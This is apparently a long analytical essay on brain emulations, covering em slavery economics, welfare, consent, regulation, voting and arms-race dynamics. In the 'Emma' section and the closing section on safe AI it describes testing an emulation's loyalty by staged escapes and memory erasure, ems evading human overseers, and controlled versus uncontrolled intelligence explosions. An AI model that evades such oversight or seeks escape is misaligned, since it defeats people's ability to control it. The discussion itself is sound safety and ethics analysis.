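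Hanson thinks there are few such jobs, and explains why in Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable*. A boss who can watch each rower in a galley can whip the ones who slack. A boss who sees only when the ship arrives can't tell how hard any one rower worked, because wind and luck affect the time too. Suppose the boss whips the whole crew of a hundred whenever the voyage takes more than ten days, and one rower's slacking raises the chance of that from 50% to 50.5%. However painful the whipping, the rower can do little to avoid it, so the threat produces little extra effort. Workers also know things the boss doesn't, such as when a customer is about to leave, and have to be willing to act on them. Resentful workers can do damage that is hard to trace. These problems are worst in complex work, which is why, on Hanson's reading of the literature, owners beat artisans and household slaves less than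 field hands and paid them more.

Caplan replies that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit. Free workers would leave an employer who hurt them, so the rarity of pain in modern offices doesn't show that pain fails to motivate. In the exchange on Econlib, he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He grants that Soviet and Nazi camp labour was usually unproductive, but says the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson is unimpressed that Caplan calls the scientists a powerful example while conceding that camp labour was usually unproductive. The scientists also had privileges and patriotic reasons to want the bomb, so their success doesn't show how much fear contributed.

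Caplan and Hanson disagree about how well an owner could judge what an em can achieve, and each is right about a different kind of work. If a million copies will draft the same kind of contract from the same saved state, a few trials show what all of them can do. But when an em has to settle a lawsuit unlike any other, the owner can find out what it could have achieved only by having another copy do the whole job. Hanson adds that ems with the same original would still differ in training and experience. Caplan's scheme therefore suits short tasks that many copies repeat. Since Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an em economy, slavery could be practical for more of that work than his remarks on complex jobs suggest.

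Ems' speed would make it harder for human owners to supervise them. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, calculates that an owner who checked on workers once a day would see ordinary ems once every three or four years of the ems' time, about as often as a shipowner saw the crew of a very long voyage a few centuries ago. The owner would need em overseers, who might feel about other ems the way human managers feel about their staff. McCluskey also asks what would stop ems from starting their own company and growing rich before any human noticed. The owner could respond by copying a single overseer who had passed every loyalty test, but would then depend entirely on that overseer.

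The two also disagree about docility. In his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan asks why anyone would copy people who weren't humble workaholics, content to serve. Hanson replies that obedience has drawbacks, since employers often want someone who will take the initiative or persuade a client. He found no data on docility in slaves. In personality research, docility is part of a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. This evidence is indirect because it describes averages among free workers. An owner could make many copies of one person who was both docile and brilliant, and so would need to find only one such person among millions.

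### The slaveholder's margin

An owner profits only if an em's work sells for more than the em costs to run. In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson uses this to warn anyone who wants to raise ems' pay by law. He starts from a column on Russian serfdom by the economist Paul Krugman, who argues that there is no point in enslaving a man unless his free wage would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. By 1300 western Europe was so crowded that wages were close to that cost, and serfdom had withered away. In the 16th century, gunpowder let Russia take rich farmland from the steppe nomads. Labour became scarce and free wages were likely to rise, so the landowners tied the peasants to the land.

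Hanson supposes that an em costs $10 a year to run. If a minimum wage or a limit on copying raises em wages to $100 a year, many people will be tempted to make secret copies and force them to work. If the wage is $10.50, a slave brings in a profit of 50 cents a year, and the cost of secrecy could easily use that up. If a slaveholder has a 1% chance of being caught each year, a fine of $50 per slave would cancel the 50-cent profit, but it would take a fine of $9,000 to cancel the $90 profit from the higher wage. Hanson concludes that letting wages fall to near subsistence is a more robust protection against hidden slavery than searching every object that might contain a computer.

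He assumes that a slave's work is worth the same as a free em's. The table shows the yearly profit on one slave if its work is worth less or more.

| Value of the slave's work | Free wage $10.50 | Free wage $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% less than a free em's | a loss of 2.5 cents | $85 |
| The same | 50 cents | $90 |
| 20% more | $2.60 | $110 |

At the high wage, slavery is profitable in every row. At the low wage, it depends on whether fear makes ems work better, which Hanson and Caplan disagree about. If resentment cuts output by 5%, slaveholders lose money. If buyers will pay 5% more for work by free ems, slaveholders only break even, before paying for secrecy. If fear raises output by 20%, slaveholders make five times as much as they would without it, and can undercut free ems until the free ems can't pay for their hardware. Low wages therefore protect ems well if Hanson is right about motivation,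 but put them in danger if Caplan is right.

A reader of *The Future of Slavery* suggests a way an owner might avoid the cost of supervising ems. When margins are thin, even cheap monitoring would use up the whole profit. But an owner could raise one em under severe punishment, copy it, and only pretend to watch the copies, which would spread the cost of the punishment over all of them. The same reader thinks any effect on output would still matter more than the saving.

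This calculation leaves out a purpose of the wage floor, which is to give free ems money to spare. At $100 a year, a free em has $90 left after its running cost, so it can rest, save for retirement, leave a bad employer or survive a bad year. At $10.50 it can do almost none of this. Low wages discourage slavery by leaving free ems with almost nothing that an owner could take. But a floor also reduces the number of ems. By the formula in the worked example, with capital fixed, employers would hire about 280 times as many ems at $10.50 as at $100. Hanson would count the missing ems as a large loss, while someone who cares only about how well existing ems live would not.

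Governments could also support ems without raising the price of their work. A yearly payment to each registered em would leave the slaveholder's margin at 50 cents. But if every new copy qualified, ems would copy themselves to collect the money. If the government responded by limiting copies, labour would become scarce and wages would rise again.

### Whether the lives would be worth living

Hanson objects to calling poor ems slaves. "Having a low wage is just not like being a slave," he writes in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*. Most people who ever lived were poor, and most of them were not slaves. He adds that poor ems would still live in comfort. Another participant answers that comfort improves a life only so much, and that ems who care about their surroundings may lose work to ems who don't.

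Hanson's comparison with the past did not comfort Caplan. In his Econlib review, Caplan imagines telling a middle-class parent that their child will earn a subsistence wage, and offering as consolation that nearly every animal in history also lived at subsistence. Hanson replied that he wants readers to consider the fact and isn't telling them not to worry. He has also said that anyone who thinks such lives aren't worth living should probably think the same of most of their ancestors' lives. One can accept this and still wish that those ancestors had lived better, rather than that there had been more of them.

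A more difficult question is how anyone would know whether an em's life was worth living. Hanson trusts ems' own judgement, and urges critics to look at the em world through the eyes of its typical residents before rejecting it. But in his 1994 essay he predicts that copying will select people who value life "even when life is hard". Lenders need ems who want to go on living and who repay their loans, whether or not they enjoy their lives. Suppose one em is cheerful but would rather end than work without holidays, and another is miserable but terrified of death. The second will accept worse terms and leave more copies. After enough rounds of copying, nearly every em would say it wanted to live, even if its life contained little happiness. Some people already keep going for the sake of others while thinking that their own lives aren't worth living.

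Selection might still favour ems who enjoy their work, as Assadi suggested. According to the reading-group notes, Bostrom finds it unclear whether ems who worked all the time would be happy, though injury and other present causes of misery would be gone. If there were a trillion ems, the difference between lives slightly better than nothing and lives slightly worse would be the difference between a great good and a catastrophe, and the two might look the same from outside.

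### When the work dries up

Even ems with good lives could lose them suddenly. When wages fall below the cost of living, human workers can live for a while on savings, relatives or the state, but an em without savings stops running. If wages were already at subsistence and a recession cut output per em by 10%, the worked example's formula implies that the workforce would have to shrink by 23% before wages covered running costs again. About 73 million of the example's 316 million workers would have to stop running. An improved model of em could also end the lives of those it replaced. Some ems may not mind ending, but many of those affected would not have agreed to it and would have good reason to fight.

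An em can also save money without being deleted. Hanson notes in *The Future of Slavery* that a poor em can run more slowly and stay free. If cost is proportional to speed, an em that needs $10,000 a year at human speed needs $10 a year at a thousandth of that speed. At 5% interest, savings of $200, about a week's pay, would cover that indefinitely. The sum would be larger if memory made up most of the cost, as it does on today's hardware, because a slow em needs as much memory as a fast one. An em could also stop running and wait in cheap storage for better times.

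Ownership determines which ems get these chances. A free em can save a week's pay, but an indebted em can do so only if its creditors have no claim on its savings. A firm that owns a redundant em has no financial reason to keep it running at any speed, though it might store one copy in case demand returns.

### People who cannot consent

The ems discussed so far were scanned from healthy adults who could at least have refused. Hanson expects the first ems to come from successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, which is partly why he doubts that they would become slaves. He also expects laboratories to start scanning the most promising young children soon afterwards, by a method that destroys the brain. A child could not validly consent to that, and neither could a parent on the child's behalf, under any ordinary understanding of parental rights.

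Adult consent has problems of its own. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) reviews the moral questions raised by emulating animals and people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compares making a human em to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, since the process will probably destroy the original brain. A volunteer can accept the risk of dying, but it is less clear that they can accept the risk of a damaged mind on behalf of the em who wakes up. Sandberg says that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of".

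Self-ownership would not be enough to protect such an em. It might have every legal right and still be unable to earn its running cost or say what it wanted. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asked when anyone should switch off a rights holder whose existence isn't worth experiencing, and whether to store it indefinitely instead. A stored em might be repaired later, but someone has to make that decision and pay for the storage. Sandberg suggested assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the brain it imitates. For animals, this would mean giving a virtual mouse virtual painkillers. This is the safer assumption, because little is lost if the mouse didn't need them.

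Without coordination, a laboratory that stored and cared for its failed emulations would spend money that its rivals saved. Sandberg also asked who owns a brain scan. If the laboratory does, it can keep running the scan until one version works, and each failed version is someone it may have harmed.

### Emma

Ems could be damaged by accident, but the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what could go wrong when careful engineers deliberately try to make an emulation safe. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is not strictly an em, because she has no single human original, and so nobody agreed to become her.

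Emma spends millions of subjective years in confusion before she can think coherently. OpenMind then tests what she values. It lets her believe that she has escaped, offers her chances to copy herself or destroy her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses wrongly. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. For office work, it starts her from a state in which she believes she is just back from a nice holiday. After about ten million subjective years, which take just under two calendar years, customers can hire her. OpenMind tests copies of her for another ten billion subjective years before mass release.

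Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They argue that each wrong comes from a sensible precaution, though they don't claim that all ten are likely to happen to a typical emulation, or that safe and decent treatment is impossible. For example, to learn how Emma would behave if she were free, the engineers have to deceive her into believing that she is. Shulman's loyalty tests, with their staged bribes and unlocked tills, would work the same way.

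Bradley and Saad argue that even if Emma were happy to serve, her consent would count for little, because OpenMind produced it by deceiving and altering her. One of Caplan's readers suggested copying people who already enjoy servitude. The objection has less force against a copy of a volunteer who liked serving others before being scanned. But the volunteer's consent covers only what they understood, and hardly anyone could understand what it means to serve for a thousand years.

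OpenMind could also try to make up for the harm with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that firms would pay for this, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They add that a gift doesn't cancel a wrong, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle someone to punch her. Pleasure for the final Emma also wouldn't compensate the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

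They also don't think OpenMind can plead self-defence. Most of the versions it destroyed were no immediate threat, and any danger Emma posed existed because OpenMind had created her. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have solved these problems.

Ems copied from particular people would need less of this treatment than Emma, because they would start with ordinary human motives and a known history. Hanson's approach would spare them most of it. The law would leave their minds alone and punish them if they committed crimes, as it does with humans. But the public would then live among fast, copyable people whose loyalties nobody had tested. A society could reduce that risk without anyone owning an em, by testing volunteers before the scan, with their knowledge, and by limiting how many copies of one person may hold dangerous jobs.

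OpenMind can also say in its defence that if it slowed down to treat Emma well, a rival would capture the market first. In a world without coordination, every firm could truthfully say this. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting conscious emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics, and the thin margins of an em economy support that view. A firm that gave its ems privacy, days off and the right to refuse to be copied would have higher costs than one that didn't. When an em costs $10 a year and its work sells for $10.50, the firm can spend at most 50 cents a year on these protections without losing money.

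## Could rules be imposed once the competition has begun?

A law could remove the firms' excuse by making them all spend the same on their ems' privacy, rest and consent. But it would apply only inside one country, and a firm could escape it, or any other national rule for ems, by sending its ems abroad as files.

### Where the law stands

No law or treaty appears to mention brain emulations. The nearest international text is UNESCO's set of recommendations on neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025. UNESCO defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. That definition might cover the scan but probably not the em. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no treaty obligations. Four American states treat neural data as sensitive personal information, which might give people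 some control over their scans. After Eon's virtual fly appeared, ORF's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) urged India to regulate neural data, but it proposed no rules on who may copy or run an em.

Some American states have already passed laws that could settle an em's legal status. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes the first, which Idaho passed in 2022. It denies personhood to "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", among other things. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states that would deny AI systems personhood or consciousness, or do something related. Four have become law. The one Tennessee enacted in April 2026 excludes software programs and machines of any type from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. An em is a software program, so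 in Tennessee it probably could not own savings, sign a contract or sue. News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future* reports that Ohio's bill covers any software that can simulate human-like cognitive functions, which would include ems.

None of these laws would limit how many ems anyone could make. They would tend to make ems property, which Hanson advised against.

### A ban

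If everyone obeyed a worldwide ban on emulation, it would protect human wages and prevent any harm to ems, but it would also give up all the growth that ems could bring. Hanson expects such a ban to be popular, because voters who already object to genetic modification and foreign workers would object even more to competition from "machine-people". But he doubts that it would last. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would eventually develop ems, so the ban would only delay them. Even a world government might miss people who made copies in secret and hid them with cryptography.

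Delay could make the start less equal as well as more abrupt. If computers were already cheap when ems arrived, the first few ems could run very fast from the beginning. They would gain a lot of experience before anyone else was scanned, and latecomers might never catch up.

In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considers whether to permit an em world at all. Fast ems might solve problems such as global warming. But Baum worries that they might not be conscious, and expects them to find a way to take all the income of biological humans. Because the technology is probably decades or centuries away, the decision for now is whether to slow the research that leads to it. That research has other benefits, since neuroscience improves medicine and better imaging helps people monitor pollution and find landmines.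 Baum thinks these benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term, though some lines of research may eventually need restrictions.

Hanson instead wants to subsidise technologies that would bring ems sooner. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) calls this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

### A limit on copying

A government could instead allow ems but limit their number. The table shows the worked example under different limits on the total workforce, with capital fixed and each em costing $10,000 a year to run.

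| Workers allowed | Wage | Total output | Yearly profit on a secret copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (no ems) | $100,000 | $167 billion | $90,000 |
| 10 million | $39,800 | $660 billion | $29,800 |
| 100 million | $15,800 | $2.6 trillion | $5,800 |
| No limit (316 million) | $10,000 | $5.3 trillion | $0 |

A limit of 10 million ems keeps wages at about four times the em subsistence wage, but the economy produces only an eighth of what it could. It also makes a secret copy worth almost $30,000 a year, so the police would have to be good at finding hidden computers. Shulman suspects that governments could not easily enforce such rules without em police officers. A state could employ these officers if it only limited copying, but not if it banned ems entirely.

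A government that guaranteed every em an income would also need to limit copying. Bostrom argues that unrestricted copying would quickly bankrupt the programme, even in an economy that grew extremely fast. Settling space would not prevent this, because even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the time elapsed, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow that.

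### Two taxes

Hanson suggested taxing ems and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose. The tax could be small. Suppose a government wants to bring all one million human workers in the example back up to $100,000 a year. A tax of $307 a year per em raises the cost of running one to $10,307, so copying stops at 293 million workers and the wage settles at that level. The tax raises about $90 billion, enough to pay every human worker the missing $89,700. Total output is about 4% lower than without the tax, but still 30 times what it was before copying.

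This costs far less than a limit of 10 million workers, which would cut output by 87% and still leave humans on $39,800. But ems could avoid the tax by moving to an untaxed country, where an employer could offer the same work for 3% less. That is enough to win the business when pay barely covers the hardware. The government could instead tax buyers of em work, wherever the em runs, if it could find out which contracts an em had drafted. Hanson's own doubts are political. Somebody has to identify the losers, and political systems have often missed deals that would have benefited everyone.

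Bostrom's tax is instead meant to stop competition from removing minds that enjoy life. A government could ban ems from outsourcing their thinking to hired modules, but Bostrom considers a ban crude and costly, because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. If one module raises an em's output by 20% and another by 2%, a tax worth 5% of output would leave only the first worth hiring. Because many minds without eudaemonic traits would be harmless or useful, he would act only against those that reduced the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

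Officials would have trouble deciding what counts as outsourcing, since an em that uses a calculator also hands over part of its thinking. The tax might also have to be heavy. In the earlier wealth example, fitness-maximisers doubled their wealth every month and eudaemonic agents every two months. To stop the fitness-maximisers' share from growing, the government would have to take roughly half of their returns and give them to eudaemonic agents, so that everybody's wealth doubled about every two months. A rival country of the same size that doubled its wealth every month would be 64 times as rich after a year, which is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep such a policy.

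### Votes

Laws also depend on who can vote for them. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion, researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what would happen to democracy if people could be copied repeatedly. If every copy had a vote, people could buy elections by paying for copies. At a running cost of $10,000 a year per em, or $1.14 an hour, a candidate whose supporters could copy themselves for an hour on polling day could add 10,000 votes for $11,400.

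A commenter on *Ideas wanted* argued that giving each copy a vote would force a society either to restrict legal copying severely or to leave most copies without votes. A waiting period would not work well. If copies could vote after 18 years of experience, an em running at a thousand times human speed would qualify in less than a week. If they had to wait 18 calendar years, the same em would spend 18,000 subjective years without a vote. Requiring copies to differ from their originals would not work well either, because an em could alter its copies just enough to pass.

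The most stable rule would give each scanned person one vote and divide it among their copies, so that copying never created voting power. If the 315 million ems in the worked example descended from 50 people, they would have 50 votes in total, against a million for the humans. That would protect human savings from hostile legislation, at least in theory. But a copy that had lived its own life for centuries would hold about one six-millionth of a vote, and might reasonably feel no loyalty to the resulting parliament. People might also get around the rule by building new minds that were not copies of anyone.

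Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) discusses a more general form of this problem, in which mass-produced minds have very strong claims to resources and influence. Giving each mind an equal vote hands control to whoever can make the most minds, while dividing the vote treats many of them as fractions of a person. Hanson suggests that large copy families could easily find candidates to represent them in a legislature. That would give these families a voice, but somebody would still have to decide how many seats each one received.

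If copies receive full votes before copying is limited, any limit will need the approval of those it restricts. A society that wants both full votes for copies and a limit on copying would have to pass the limit first.

### Seven months

Most of these rules would slow the economy of the country that adopted them. Shulman argues that competition between countries could therefore undermine the rules. If an em economy doubles in weeks, a country that permits what others forbid could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to prevent this. If they kept them, the lax country's values might spread with its influence, perhaps by force, and a large enough lead could let it disarm everyone else.

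Suppose a country with 1% of world output allows ems and its economy doubles every month, while the rest of the world barely grows. The rest of the world starts out 99 times as large, so the country matches its output after about 6.6 doublings, or just under seven months. A country starting with 0.1% would need about ten months, only three or so more. The danger would be easy to underestimate, because halfway through the seven months the first country would still have less than a tenth of world output.

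A smaller growth advantage would take longer to matter but would still produce a large gap within a year. Suppose two countries with economies of equal size both allow ems, but one forbids the most ruthless uses of deletion, and its economy doubles every five weeks instead of every four. After a year, the laxer country is six times as rich.

Strict countries could avoid falling behind by giving up their rules. If the rest of the world allowed ems after three months, it would still be 12 times as large as the country that started first, and could then grow just as fast. So Shulman's argument gives more reason to expect that a rule would collapse than that a small country would control the world.

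### Power stations, chips and sanctions

The argument depends heavily on how fast an em economy would grow. In the next table, the rest of the world is assumed to double its output every 15 years, as it does now.

| Em economy doubles every | Catches up from 1% of world output | Catches up from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| Year | 7 years | 11 years |
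| 5 years | 50 years | 75 years |

Governments would have half a century to negotiate if the economy doubled every five years, which is still three times as fast as today. If it doubled every month, the contest could be over before governments got most treaties past a first draft.

A monthly doubling would require much more than new workers. Unless em work needs less energy per dollar than ours, a country with 1% of the world's power stations would have to build about a hundred times as many within seven months. A solar panel today needs roughly a year to generate as much energy as went into making it, so a country that used all its solar power to make more panels could double its supply in about eight months at best. If its economy grew at the same rate, it would need nearly five years to catch up from 1%. Fast ems might well invent something better, but thinking a thousand times faster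 wouldn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

Chips are an even narrower bottleneck. A few companies, mostly in East Asia and the United States, make nearly all the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch firm. A small country that had to import its chips would soon stop growing if exporters stopped selling to it, although its existing ems would keep working. It could build its own chip factories, but that takes years even with ample money and expert help.

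Ordinary trade sanctions would be less effective. Em work arrives as text and software, so a contract drafted by an em can pass as a human lawyer's, and buyers who pay a tenth of the usual price have little reason to check who did the work. If sanctions lengthened the em economy's doubling time from one month to two, they would postpone parity only from about seven months to 13. Delaying it for ten years would require a doubling time of about 16 months.

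The argument so far assumes a small country. A great power with a quarter of world output, its own energy and its own chip industry would match the output of the rest of the world in about seven weeks if its economy doubled every month. If it had nuclear weapons, other countries could hardly threaten to attack it. Baum notes in Scientific American that a few large bombs could destroy the whole population of a few giant em cities, but a nuclear power could retaliate. Small countries would therefore have to obey a rule that the great powers enforced, but the great powers would first have to commit to following it themselves.

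### Whether a few states could enforce a rule

The states that control chip production could probably enforce an agreement among themselves as long as ems needed a lot of hardware. The LessWrong memo estimates that one em today would need about 20,000 chips. They would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as a small town, which would be hard to hide from inspectors. But that em would cost $350 million a year, so hardly anyone would want to run it for its labour.

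Ems would start to compete with the best-paid humans when running one costs around $2 million a year. If the price falls because each chip does more, an em would by then need as much computing as about 115 of today's chips provide. At $10,000 a year, it would need less than one. If costs halve every two years, the fall from $2 million to $10,000 would take about 15 years. During that time, ems would be worth running and inspectors might still find them, although a hundred chips are already much easier to hide than 20,000. Later hardware could make inspection almost hopeless. Hanson imagines an em with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a human and uses 16 watts, about as much as a bright LED bulb.

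Agreeing on a rule also achieves little if nobody can check whether others are keeping it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that this problem might make agreements on AI infeasible even if states could settle on the rules. Baker examines how inspectors checked three types of nuclear agreement and applies the lessons to AI development that uses thousands of chips. Early ems would also need thousands of chips, but cheap ones would not. Shulman's joint inspection teams of copies might be able to check a treaty on cheap ems, but only if both sides already had ems they trusted.

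People who expect regulation to fail sometimes point to the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses how software minds differ from these weapons. Ems are harder to control because a government that gives them up loses income, whereas giving up bombs saves money. A stolen em can also be copied, unlike a stolen bomb. But an em hidden from the law earns nothing until it sells its work, and those sales may expose it.

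Public opinion could also change quickly. Bostrom suggests that a series of disasters might convince states that a divided world was too dangerous, and that better surveillance and lie detection could help them act together. But if the disasters came from ems, states would be negotiating after the competition had begun, when some were already much richer because of it.

### Using the em era to build safe AI

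The rules might not need to last long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that a world of ems would not be stable, because if human researchers can design an AI that matches people in every task, ems can do so sooner. Salamon lists four stable outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself), and an uncontrolled one. The important question is then whether ems would make a good outcome more likely, and Salamon thinks they probably would.

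The main reason is that the leading country would have time to think. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and ran its ems at a thousand times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Even a one-month lead would give it 83 years. Designers could also prepare some of those measures in advance, because ems would be much more like people than an unfamiliar AI. They could test the same em repeatedly and place it in a carefully limited role, though Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this.

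These figures may be far too generous for early ems. At five times human speed, the LessWrong memo's ceiling for present hardware, a four-year lead gives only 20 subjective years. Experiments also would not speed up with the researchers. If training an AI system takes 30 days, an em at a thousand times human speed waits 82 subjective years for the result and can get only 12 such results in sequence per calendar year. Hanson expects the whole em era to last perhaps a year or two, which could be enough time for a great deal of mathematics but very little trial and error.

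Salamon sees an advantage in computers that are slow relative to ems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Ems that sped up along with their computers would not experience this decline and could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives further reasons for optimism. A later transition from ems to AI should be less explosive because ems would already be fast and numerous, and controllers may find an AI easier to control if it is not much smarter than they are. But a slower transition also makes it more likely that several powers will share the lead. Without coordination, every rival with fast ems would also have centuries to think, and one of them might use the time to build an AI without waiting for the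 safety work. The leader would benefit from its extra years only while it stayed ahead or could stop the others, which again requires an enforceable rule.

The plan also needs ems to come before AI. Salamon was least certain about this part, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would all help people build brain-like AI too. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that if anyone ever creates emulations, it will probably be in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both. Salamon also mentions that people might use a partly controlled AI to develop ems, which would then help design a more advanced AI. The first AI would have to be capable enough to develop ems but still safe enough to use, and its owners would have to hold back from building anything stronger until the ems were ready.
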